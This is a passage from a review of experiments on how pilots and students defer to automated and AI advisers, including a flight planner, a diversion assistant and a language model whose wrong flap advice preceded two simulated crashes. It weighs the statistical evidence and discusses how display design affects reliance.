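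The number of wrong directives that students followed also varied widely around the average of 3.92. Of the 39 students whose responses Skitka analysed, 9 followed all six, 9 followed five, and 10 followed two or fewer, only one of whom followed none. A training programme built around the average would be too gentle for some trainees and unnecessary for others.

This experiment is limited as evidence about pilots because the students had minutes of practice instead of years and faced no consequences for pressing a wrong button. The aid also failed on 12 events in 100, far more often than an airline would tolerate. Frequent failures give people more chances to learn to check, so a more reliable aid could lead people to agree with wrong advice at a higher rate, as the earlier arithmetic on the value of checking suggests. In a follow-up with 144 students, which also tested crews and training,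 the students followed a similar average of 3.25 out of six wrong directives.

### Doubtful students who deferred anyway

The students underrated the aid, so excessive trust, at least as they reported it, does not explain these results. Three of the 40 described the aid as completely reliable, but even they estimated its failure rate at above zero.

Even much higher trust in the aid would not have justified following it over a gauge that was always right. A student who believed the aid was right 99% of the time should still have concluded, when the two disagreed, that the aid was wrong. High trust could justify not checking the gauge, but a student who expected nearly one directive in five to be wrong had good reason to check, especially when the gauge was on the same screen.

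Students who trusted the aid less, estimating that it gave more wrong directives, followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). In the paper's discussion section, Skitka reports the opposite, that the most trusting students made the fewest errors, but the signs in the table of correlations contradict this. The causation could also run from behaviour to trust, because a student who catches more wrong directives has more of them to count.

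Students who thought the aid helped them respond more accurately made more commission errors (r = 0.59), and they were right that it helped, at least on most events. A person can therefore know that an aid is often wrong, correctly believe that it is useful, and still follow it when it is wrong. Telling these students the aid's true error rate would not have made them more careful, because the aid was wrong less often than they thought.

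### Scenarios with both sources in view

Students in Skitka's three written scenarios could see what both the computer and the gauges indicated, and on average they favoured neither. The 95% margins of error, which can be calculated from the number of students and the spread of their scores, are consistent with students choosing the computer 46% to 55% of the time in the aircraft scenario, 43% to 56% in the car scenario and 44% to 60% in the power station scenario. A slight preference for computers is therefore possible, but it could hardly explain why students in the screen task followed 65% of wrong directives against gauges that they knew to be perfect.

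The scenarios therefore suggest that the students in the screen task had not taken in the contrary evidence. They don't show whether a student never looked at the gauge or looked without noticing what it showed. Manzey and colleagues later found that looking without noticing was common. Students answering the scenarios also had time to think and no joystick to hold. Somebody who weighs two sources sensibly on paper might discount one of them when ten seconds remain and a target is drifting off centre.

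The preference for action found in the car and nuclear scenarios also complicates the earlier results. In Skitka's other experiments, the aid consistently recommended doing something, while the gauges generally indicated no action or a different one. Some of the students who pressed the wrong button may have done so because they preferred to act, not because they trusted the aid. The pilots who received the false fire warning also faced both an automated message and a call to act.

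Risk changed the strength of this preference. In the car scenario, students tended to side with whichever source told them to stop and turn off the engine when they were in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one, where stopping carried its own risk. In the nuclear scenario, they favoured a shutdown more strongly when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity than when it posed no danger to health. This is prudent up to a point, because a false alarm may do much less harm than a missed emergency. But in the aircraft scenario, the two sources recommended shutting down different engines, so neither choice was the cautious one, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference to the students' choices.

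Skitka also gave the students personality questionnaires. In each scenario, one trait correlated weakly (0.26 or 0.27) with choosing the computer, but the trait differed across the three scenarios. The traits were closed-mindedness, intolerance of ambiguity and a preference for order. With about ten traits tested per scenario, chance alone would often produce one such correlation, so these results give an airline no basis for selecting pilots by personality.

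### A poor route from a flight planner

In the screen task, anyone who read the gauges could see the right answer. Routing around bad weather is harder because pilots have to compare several imperfect routes, and it is much more like choosing a diversion airport. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave this task to 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

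Each pilot used one of three versions of a computer planner, with ten pilots to a version:

1. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on a weather map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time.
2. In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
3. In the automatic version, they had both of these tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start.

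All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The third was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet, in an aircraft that could climb only to 33,000. The planner, which treated the forecast as certain, automatically suggested a route to the east, between two severe storms that might grow and merge. A western route was better, and the planner would have found it if the pilot had allowed light turbulence and rain.

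One of the 10 pilots with the sketching version chose the poor eastern route, compared with 3 of the 10 with the on-request version and 4 of the 10 with the automatic one. If the sketching group is the unaided baseline, agreement was 30 percentage points higher with the automatic version, which is 0.33 of the possible 90-point increase. That estimate is very uncertain because, with ten pilots in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). The third case alone is therefore weak evidence that the suggestion caused the poor choices.

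The other cases add to the evidence. This table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route or, in the second and fourth cases, a route on the same side of the storm.

| Case | Quality of the suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable, with less margin from the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
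| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Acceptable, slightly quicker | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In every case, pilots with the automatic version chose the computer's solution more often than those who sketched, and the difference was statistically significant in the first two cases. The computer's influence sometimes helped. In the second case, four of the pilots who sketched went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group had never looked at the wind display. In the third case, a similar influence led pilots towards a route between two thunderstorms.

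The pilots who accepted the poor route had still looked at alternatives. In the third case, 9 of the 10 pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with 5 in the sketching group and 3 in the on-request group. One of them compared the suggested route with the original flight plan before looking at the weather. The pilot then sketched a western route, rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end, and took the eastern one, but preferred the western route in the debriefing.

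Several pilots with the automatic version made the same mistake. They ruled out the western route on a single criterion, saw no other plausible option and fell back on the eastern route the computer suggested, without examining it as closely. They opened the relevant displays but did not consider what would happen if the forecast around the eastern route was wrong. Counting the displays a pilot opens would not detect this mistake, and teaching pilots to look at one alternative would not prevent it. Pilots need to test the recommended route and the alternatives against the same criteria.

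Layton and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. They don't dispute that the suggestion influenced the pilots, but they object that the word doesn't explain how. The word is still a suitable name for the behaviour itself.

The first case shows how the influence could work without any change in trust. Pilots who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time. At one point they had to zoom in and decide whether to turn towards the destination or stay further north, and the display showed how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a wider margin, and some talked aloud about the storm moving or growing. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at a finished line on a national map and decided it looked fine. They had access to the same weather information, but nothing in the task led them to consider that turn, where the information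 mattered most.

The wrong directives in Skitka's screen task were scripted, but the planner produced the faulty eastern route itself, in weather the researchers had chosen to expose its weakness. There was only one such case, and it always came third, after two sound suggestions. Pilots may have trusted the third suggestion more for that reason, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of the weather.

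Dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground, also use such planning software. A separate report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers to find out when computer-generated plans help or harm their planning.

Removing the suggestions would not have solved the problem in the third case. One pilot in the sketching group chose the poor eastern route unprompted, by picking one point on the map at a time without comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

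## Experiments in which pilots used AI advisers

Only two published experiments appear to have recorded what pilots do when an AI adviser recommends the wrong thing. Of the 18 pilots who received a wrong recommendation, 11 followed it. In one experiment, the researchers built a flaw into an aid for choosing diversion airports, while in the other a language model made the mistake on its own. The numbers are too small and the situations too different to give a general rate, but both studies show in some detail how the pilots came to agree.

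### A diversion assistant that ignored traffic

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator. A tablet beside it showed a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with runway, weather and operational information, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. The pilots thought aloud and announced where they would divert, but did not have to fly there. Eight pilots used each version of the assistant.

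| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | Not available | Facts about each airport, nearest first |
| Recommendations | Not available | Up to three recommended airports, with yellow and red highlights on criteria barely met or not met |
| Hints | Yellow and red highlights on possible limitations | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendation |
| Hints and recommendations | Same highlights as the hints version | Same display as the recommendations version |

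The plain table was the unaided baseline, but it was already better than what pilots have today, because they normally gather these facts from several places.

Every pilot worked through three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off on a flight from Geneva to London. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. This was a sound choice, which the researchers included to establish trust.

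In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. The assistant recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected pilots to disagree, because four other pilots who had helped to design the scenarios had said that they would go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. All 24 pilots with an AI version chose Casablanca, but so did 7 of the 8 pilots without any AI, so the agreement is not clear evidence of deference. Fourteen pilots said that they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

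The flaw was in the third scenario, where the assistant took no account of traffic. On a flight from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, Hamburg's usual alternate, which has good ground connections for the passengers. But every other aircraft bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real event the scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up. Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig were workable, but the researchers gave them slightly worse weather so that Hanover would look attractive at first glance.

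The researchers had told the pilots that the AI used only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to consider whatever they would on a real flight. The four pilots in the design group raised the traffic problem without prompting, so it was reasonable to expect the others to think of it. Any pilot who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room. Following the recommendation was a commission error, even though nothing on the screen contradicted it, because pilots could have found the contrary evidence by asking.

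| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Avoided Hanover for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely as those with the plain table to choose Hanover without considering traffic. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39.18, so the data are compatible with almost no effect and with a very large one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant increase (p = 0.02). The results differ because they tested only for an increase, while the interval allows for a change in either direction and uses an approximation that works poorly with so few pilots. A two-sided version of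 their test gives p = 0.04. If one more pilot with the plain table had chosen Hanover without considering traffic, the ratio would have been 3 and even the one-sided p-value would have been 0.07. The ratios for hints (4) and for hints with recommendations (3) were not significant.

Pilots agreed with wrong advice at a rate of 0.75, compared with a rate of 0.125 for the same choice without recommendations. This increase was 0.71 of the largest possible. When the flight planner that Layton and colleagues tested in the 1990s suggested a poor route, the increase was 0.33 of the largest possible. With eight and ten pilots per group, the difference between the two experiments may be due to chance.

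The counts are only weak evidence that the recommendation stopped pilots from thinking about traffic. Five pilots with the plain table mentioned traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, compared with two who had recommendations, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 30% of the time. Three pilots with the plain table gave no sign of having thought of traffic, but two of them still avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer. All six pilots who overlooked traffic with recommendations went to Hanover. The recommendation may therefore have done part of its harm by steering pilots to Hanover who would have overlooked the traffic anyway. An instructor who marked only the final choice would have passed the two pilots who went to Berlin, although they had also overlooked the traffic.

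### The influence of red highlights

Half the pilots with hints chose Hanover, although that version made no recommendation. The red highlighting may explain this. Some airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking action reported as "medium to good", and all three AI versions marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed it in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots with the AI versions found the red hard to ignore even though they judged that the braking action was not critical, and one said the colour had made Hanover worth considering.

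The highlights also make it harder to tell what effect the recommendations had. The version with recommendations had the same red highlights and sorted the airports by the AI's evaluation instead of by flying time, so comparing it with the plain table measures the combined effect of all three features. Isolating the effect of the recommendations would have required a version that named an airport without highlighting anything.

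### How the pilots reasoned and how long they took

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage pilots to reason backward from the suggested airport, and hints to help them reason forward from the facts to a choice. To test this, they coded what each pilot said while deciding.

The medical emergency showed the clearest difference. With recommendations alone, half the pilots considered only the top airport, and the common strategies were to look for reasons against it or quickly check that it was the best. With hints alone, five of the eight used a plan they had prepared during normal flight. With both, six used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind. These six agreed with the assistant without changing their judgement, which did no harm because Casablanca was a reasonable choice.

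Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed. The pilots had mostly planned for an emergency that required landing quickly, but now they had time and needed an airport near their destination. All eight pilots given recommendations came up with their own options, so they had not simply accepted the first airport on the list. Five also considered the recommended airports, and none of them thought of the traffic. Of the three who set the recommendations aside, two did. This fits the idea that pilots notice more when they start from their own questions. But a split this clear would arise by chance about one time in nine, and careful pilots may be more likely to ignore recommendations.

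The assistant let pilots edit its criteria. When it did not recommend their favourite airport, some pilots relaxed the criteria they thought unimportant to see whether it would. Those who succeeded took the result as confirmation, but a recommendation obtained this way is not a second opinion. One pilot could not get the assistant to recommend the favoured airport and reconsidered the choice as a result, which was a better use of the feature.

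The recommendations did not save enough time to make up for their risks. In the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with the plain table, 99 seconds faster with hints and 119 seconds faster with both, though the 85-second difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. In the medical emergency, pilots were about as fast with the plain table as with recommendations or hints alone. Pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also not significant at the 5% level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots who were unprepared for a recommendation had to spend time verifying it.

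Decision times did not differ significantly between the versions when Hamburg closed. The pilots were not rushed and compared airports at length, so time pressure is unlikely to be why they overlooked the traffic. More time would not necessarily have helped, because the table they were studying did not include traffic.

### Limits of the diversion experiment

The experiment provides reasonable evidence that an assistant like this one can draw pilots towards a bad choice, but much weaker evidence about which design is safest. Six of eight pilots made the mistake with recommendations alone, and three of eight made it with hints added. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the hints had no effect. An experiment would need roughly 25 to 30 pilots per group to detect a true difference of that size reliably.

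Thirty of the 32 participants were first officers, who rank below the captain, and half the group had made no more than one diversion. Each participant decided alone. On an airline flight, the other pilot might have raised the question of traffic, or might have found Hanover just as plausible. Skitka's two-person student crews made no fewer errors than individuals, so whether a second pilot would help in this task needs testing. The experiment ended when the participant announced an airport. A real crew asking for Hanover would have spoken to a controller, who could have told them about the congestion while they still had enough fuel to choose another airport.

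The assistant scored each airport by adding up weighted subscores for fuel, weather and other criteria, using a formula the researchers had tuned by hand rather than machine learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that pilots could not tell why an airport scored well, just as they could not have with a neural network. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how pilots treat opaque recommendations presented as AI. It cannot show how they would cope with a learned model's irregular errors, because the assistant failed to account for the same thing every time and the researchers had given the pilots enough information to work out what it was.

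The airline's preferences also complicate the result. The researchers told pilots who asked that the airline would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, and 30 of the 32 chose one of these. Pilots could ask in every version, so the airline's preferences alone do not explain why recommendations made such a difference, but they may have made the recommendations more persuasive. Both the airline and the assistant favoured Hanover, while only the airline favoured Berlin. A pilot could easily have taken this as two independent reasons to choose Hanover, although neither the airline nor the assistant had taken the traffic into account.

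### A language model that confirmed a mistake

Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *A Pilot Study*, gave pilots a conversational assistant and did not plan for it to be wrong. Their 23 volunteers, many of them private pilots, flew a simulated Beech G36, a light single-engine aircraft, from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado. The aircraft was at its maximum weight, and at 39°C the air was as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet. An east wind favoured taking off uphill towards a box canyon, but the opposite direction was safer.

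Eleven pilots could ask Claude 3 Opus, a language model, questions by voice or text. The researchers had connected the model to a library containing the aircraft's manuals. The other pilots had LISA, an agent that monitored the flight and gave short warnings without being asked. LISA combined fixed rules with machine learning and drew on reports of past accidents and near-accidents.

In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power. The only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the pilot had to notice this and abandon the take-off. None of the language-model group did, compared with 80% of the LISA group. The researchers then told the pilots what had gone wrong. In the second scenario, the engine worked properly, and pilots had up to two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet. Everyone with LISA succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 with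 the language model.

Nine of those 11 never consulted the language model in the second scenario. The other two did, received wrong advice about the flaps (the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed), and crashed. Many training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, and the model applied this to the G36, but the G36's handbook called for flaps up in these conditions.

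Arnold and colleagues say that the model led directly to the two crashes, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that it gave bad advice. Seven of the 11 pilots failed to complete the climb, including both who asked the model for advice and five who did not. If the advice had made no difference, there would still have been about a 38% chance that both pilots who asked were among the seven. The wrong flap setting reduced the aircraft's performance, but the thin air, the terrain and the instinct to pull the nose up when the climb faltered were also dangerous.

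The two pilots may have agreed with the wrong advice without changing their judgement. According to Arnold and colleagues, most of the pilots already believed that some flap would help. If these two did, their first answers, the model's advice and their final answers were all wrong in the same way, so the two cases would count in the wrong-advice agreement rate but not in the switch fraction.

The advice could still have done harm. A pilot who asks about the flaps is probably unsure, and Arnold and colleagues describe the model as settling doubts that might otherwise have been useful. Nobody recorded what the two pilots thought before they asked, so this is a guess. An experiment could test it by asking pilots for a flap setting and a confidence rating before and after the advice. If the advice did harm by confirming what pilots already thought, they would keep the same setting but become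 more confident in it, and fewer would check the handbook.

The model's agreement gave the pilots almost no new information, because the model made the same overgeneralisation from training aircraft that they did.

### Why nine pilots stopped asking

Arnold and colleagues attribute the nine pilots' silence to frustration and lost trust after the first scenario, in which the whole group had failed. Many also disliked the model's long answers. Another possible explanation is that the model only responded to questions, and a pilot who had not noticed the low engine reading had no reason to ask about it. In the second scenario, the pilots were flying by hand close to the ground, with instructions not to use the autopilot, and had little chance to talk to the model. Some who gave it a middling rating said they had barely used it.

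The nine should not count as pilots who resisted wrong advice, because they received none in that scenario. At least five of them crashed anyway. An airline that measured only how often its pilots followed an assistant's advice would miss those who had stopped asking for it, and the pilots who still asked might be the least certain.

LISA's better results don't show much about how well pilots resist errors either, because its pilots did well by acting on correct warnings and the experiment did not test how they would respond to false ones. Pilots who follow every alert would do equally well as long as the alerts are right. LISA also monitored live flight data, gave warnings without being asked and drew on accidents similar to those in the scenarios, and the experiment cannot show which of these advantages mattered. Because no group flew without an assistant, it also cannot show whether the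 language model left pilots worse off than they would have been with no help.

### Newer models and the same kind of error

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on emergencies in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The best model completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of its runs. In most of the others it left the procedure unfinished, and it broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of its runs.

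The models made other mistakes similar to the flap mistake. When one engine of a twin-engined Piper caught fire, three of the four models whose reasoning the researchers examined closed the cowl flap, which controls the flow of cooling air, to starve the fire. The procedure in the Piper's handbook is to open it. For an electrical fire in a Cessna, all four at times opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire was still burning, which the handbook forbids. Each action sounds sensible to someone who knows aircraft in general but not that aircraft's procedure, so a pilot in doubt may find it convincing.

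Errors that several models share have been slower to disappear as models improve. The best model succeeded in 40% of runs on 20 tasks from scenarios in which several models shared a mistaken reason. It succeeded in 80% of runs on 20 other tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. The models had to work from memory, so an assistant with the handbook text should do better. Having the text does not guarantee a correct answer, though, since the model at Telluride made its error with the manuals in its library.

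Yuan and colleagues also gave each model each task three times. In 31% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. A pilot who gets a good answer from an assistant therefore can't assume that it will handle the same emergency correctly next time. This makes it harder to learn how much to trust the assistant than it was with the diversion assistant, whose blind spot was always the same.

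### Pilot trials from 2025 and 2026

No experiment with pilots published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have deliberately included wrong advice from an AI. The wrong flap advice was accidental, and the diversion experiment dates from 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on systems without AI for evidence that people in aviation act on incorrect automated advice.

A trial at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in autumn 2025 might have filled the gap. DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA, a digital assistant from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator. AIR-DA helped them follow air traffic control instructions during taxi and take-off, supported their decisions in cruise and helped them prepare for landing. Each pilot faced three situations, once with the assistant and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic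 decisions and measured their workload, situational awareness and trust.

These measurements could show whether pilots looked at contrary evidence before accepting a recommendation, but only if some recommendations were wrong, and DLR's announcement does not mention any wrong ones. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the European Commission's account of the trial, says the team was still evaluating the data, and no results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

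*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes a flight trial in which 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without an AI assistant that searches manuals and checklists. The researchers had worked to reduce false answers, and one member of the test team said the flights revealed what information pilots trusted. That is close to the question of deference, but the team was still analysing the results in January 2026, and Beach does not mention any deliberately wrong answers.

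Other studies had different aims. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) measured workload and errors as pilots worked through a helicopter's preflight checklist with different kinds of guidance. In *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots found DLR's advisory system for choosing an airport helpful, but helpfulness ratings don't show how pilots respond when the system is wrong. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of the same system that differed in transparency.

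Pilots notice what an aid leaves out when their task is to review it. Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz (2025), in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, showed another DLR diversion aid to 14 pilots in online sessions. Thirteen pointed out that its filter for airline airports did not cover an airline's operational needs. The pilots suggested additions such as maintenance, medical care and a second independent runway in case one closed. In the Hamburg scenario, however, six of eight pilots overlooked a missing factor when using the recommendations to make a decision. The tools and omissions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to test pilots as they make decisions with an aid as well as asking them to criticise it.

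Zhang and colleagues suspect that so few studies of this kind exist because professional pilots are expensive and hard to recruit. The AIR-DA and Learjet trials made good use of small groups by having every pilot work both with and without the assistant. If the AIR-DA trial had given each pilot one wrong recommendation, it would have more than doubled the number of pilots whose response to wrong AI advice has been recorded.

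## How display design and the aid's errors change reliance

The experiment with the Hamburg scenario was too small to show which display is safest. Other experiments focused mainly on the display. They compared commands with descriptions, added the aid's confidence or its reasons, and varied the kind of mistake the aid tended to make. The most useful ones included inaccurate advice and measured the harm it caused. Others measured trust in an aid that was never shown to be wrong, so they provide much less evidence about deference.

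### Commands and descriptions of icing

Ice on an aircraft calls for different responses depending on where it forms. Ice on the wing can make the wing stall, or abruptly lose lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose and adding power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, can make the tail stall and the nose drop, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other makes the problem worse.

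Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two displays for helping pilots deal with in-flight icing. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, which showed where the ice was, another had a command display, which recommended a response, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The displays were accurate 70% of the time. The simulator also reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had some evidence against a wrong message.

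Both displays helped pilots when accurate but left them worse off than having no aid when inaccurate. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), reporting on the wider project, give stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They do not say whether the aided figures cover both displays or only one.

Accurate information therefore prevented about 12 stalls per 100 approaches, and inaccurate information caused about 59. One wrong message cancelled the benefit of about five right ones, so the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to avoid increasing stalls overall. At 70% accuracy, these rates imply stalls on 39% of approaches, more than without the aid. The calculation assumes that pilots respond in the same way however reliable the aid is. They would probably follow a more reliable aid more readily, but they already stalled on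 89% of approaches when the information was wrong, so its errors could hardly cause many more stalls.

Inaccurate information was especially harmful with the command display. Bragg and colleagues say a command helps because it spares the crew from having to work out what action a diagnosis calls for. But working that out may also help a pilot notice a mistake. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail has to recall what tail ice does, and may then realise that the controls don't feel that way. A pilot can follow an instruction to pull back without recalling any of this.

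The cost was also high when the icing was unfamiliar, perhaps because pilots then had little knowledge to check the aid against. In a survey for the same project, 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said that they detected ice mainly by looking for it, which is no help with a tailplane they can't see. The survey also revealed misconceptions about icing. (Only 6% of the pilots who received it replied, so the percentage may not be typical.)

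Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues favour commands for urgent problems, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or there is time to think. A stall close to the ground is urgent, but a wrong action would also be very serious, so it is unclear which display their rule supports there. Under the same rule, a status display suits most diversions because the crew has time to compare airports. Descriptions can still influence people's decisions, though, as the coloured hints may have done in the Hamburg scenario.

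### Showing the aid's confidence

Pilots can't use an aid's overall reliability figure to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether continually updated information about the aid's confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid based on a neural network. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw its updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

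Showing the aid's confidence can improve a pilot's decisions even if the aid itself gets no better. Suppose that the aid and the pilot are each right 70% of the time. A pilot who knows only the aid's overall accuracy will score 70% by either always following it or always ignoring it. Now suppose that the aid shows high confidence in half the cases, where it is right 95% of the time, and low confidence in the other half, where it is right 45% of the time. A pilot who follows the aid only when its confidence is high, and is right 70% of the time in the other cases, will score 82.5%.

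The pilots who saw updated confidence were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They may therefore have avoided stalls by rejecting more wrong advice, or by accepting it and recovering sooner, which is a different but also useful skill. A pilot on an icy approach can feel how the aircraft responds and quickly change the response. A crew flying towards the wrong airport gets weaker feedback and has fewer alternatives as it uses up fuel.

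Confidence information can also fail to help. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people used an aid more accurately when they could see more of how it worked, but seeing its confidence did not have this effect. People often misjudge probabilities, in ways that vary with the task. The icing pilots had 28 approaches to learn how useful the display was, which may have made it easier to use.

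The display also has to show low confidence when the aid is likely to be wrong. In the Hamburg scenario, a confidence figure calculated from the assistant's own data could have stayed high while Hanover filled up.

### A success probability in a diversion planner

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016) studied a diversion planner that NASA was developing for airliners flown with fewer pilots. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flying hours, each acted as a ground operator. In each of six scenarios, they had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure, so each pilot made 36 decisions.

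Every pilot used all three versions of the planner. The basic version showed the recommended airport and runway, the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the probability of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%, and the third also gave the reasons for that probability. (A failed attempt means breaking off the approach, not crashing.) In all three, pilots could open the weather reports and airport charts behind the recommendation. The best option's probability was between 80% and 100% for half the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the other half.

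Pilots opened this source data for 62–65% of recommendations with the basic version, but for 28–44% when they could see a probability, with or without reasons. The researchers also recorded how often pilots looked into other airports and how many pilots accepted every recommendation.

| Behaviour | Basic version | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked into other airports, low risk | 74% | 38% | 37% |
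| Looked into other airports, high risk | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Accepted every recommendation, low risk | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Accepted every recommendation, high risk | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The probability helped pilots direct their effort. With the basic version, they looked into other airports about as often for low-risk aircraft as for high-risk ones, although they had access to the data the planner used to calculate the difference. Once they saw the probability, they searched other airports only for the high-risk aircraft, which was useful because they had six aircraft to deal with. The reasons had little further effect on how often pilots checked or searched.

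The saving carries a risk, because pilots opened the source data only 28–34% of the time when the planner showed a high probability of success. If the planner wrongly gave a poor option a high probability, the mistake would come when pilots were least likely to check. The experiment can't show how many pilots would have caught such a mistake, because the researchers didn't include any.

#### Agreement with the planner

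Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant (p > 0.10). Agreement ranged from 73% to 95%, which left little room for an increase, and a modest one could easily have gone undetected with only 12 pilots. Pilots did accept significantly more low-risk recommendations (79–95%) than high-risk ones (73–86%; p = 0.046).

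The planner always recommended the option that was best by its own calculation, so by that standard none of this agreement was over-reliance and every refusal was under-reliance. A pilot who accepted all 36 recommendations without opening a chart would have had a perfect score.

However, pilots said in interviews that services and facilities for their airline were among the most important factors in an emergency, and the planner's main criteria didn't include them. Some refusals may therefore have been sensible for reasons the planner couldn't score. The researchers would have needed an independent judgement of each airport to tell good refusals from bad ones.

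Sadler and colleagues suggest that higher risk may have made pilots doubt that the planner had found the best airport, even when they accepted its estimate of the danger. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. The reasons shown on the screen evidently did not make the planner's method clear to every pilot. One pilot suggested improving the way it chose airports, but the proposed method was effectively the one it already used.

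### Explanations and justified trust

Pilots in the NASA experiment trusted the planner most when it gave its reasons and least when it gave only an airport. The planner was equally good in all three versions, so the extra trust was an improvement only if pilots had trusted it too little without the reasons.

DLR's experiments produced a different result. Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, tested a version of DLR's system that monitors the route and the destination during normal flight. Eighteen pilots each flew two simulated flights to Munich. On one, the crosswind rose above the company's limit, and on the other, snow threatened to close both runways. Nine pilots had the basic display, while the other nine could also open pages with detailed airport data, the source of each message and the system's confidence in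 it.

The extra detail made no significant difference to overall trust. On the first general trust question, both groups averaged 3.67 out of 5 after the first flight and 3.78 after the second. But when asked after the second flight whether they had enough information to trust the system adequately, pilots with the extra pages averaged 3.78 and the others 2.67, a statistically significant difference. In a 2026 poster, Ternus similarly reports that more transparency did not necessarily increase trust but helped pilots judge whether their trust was appropriate.

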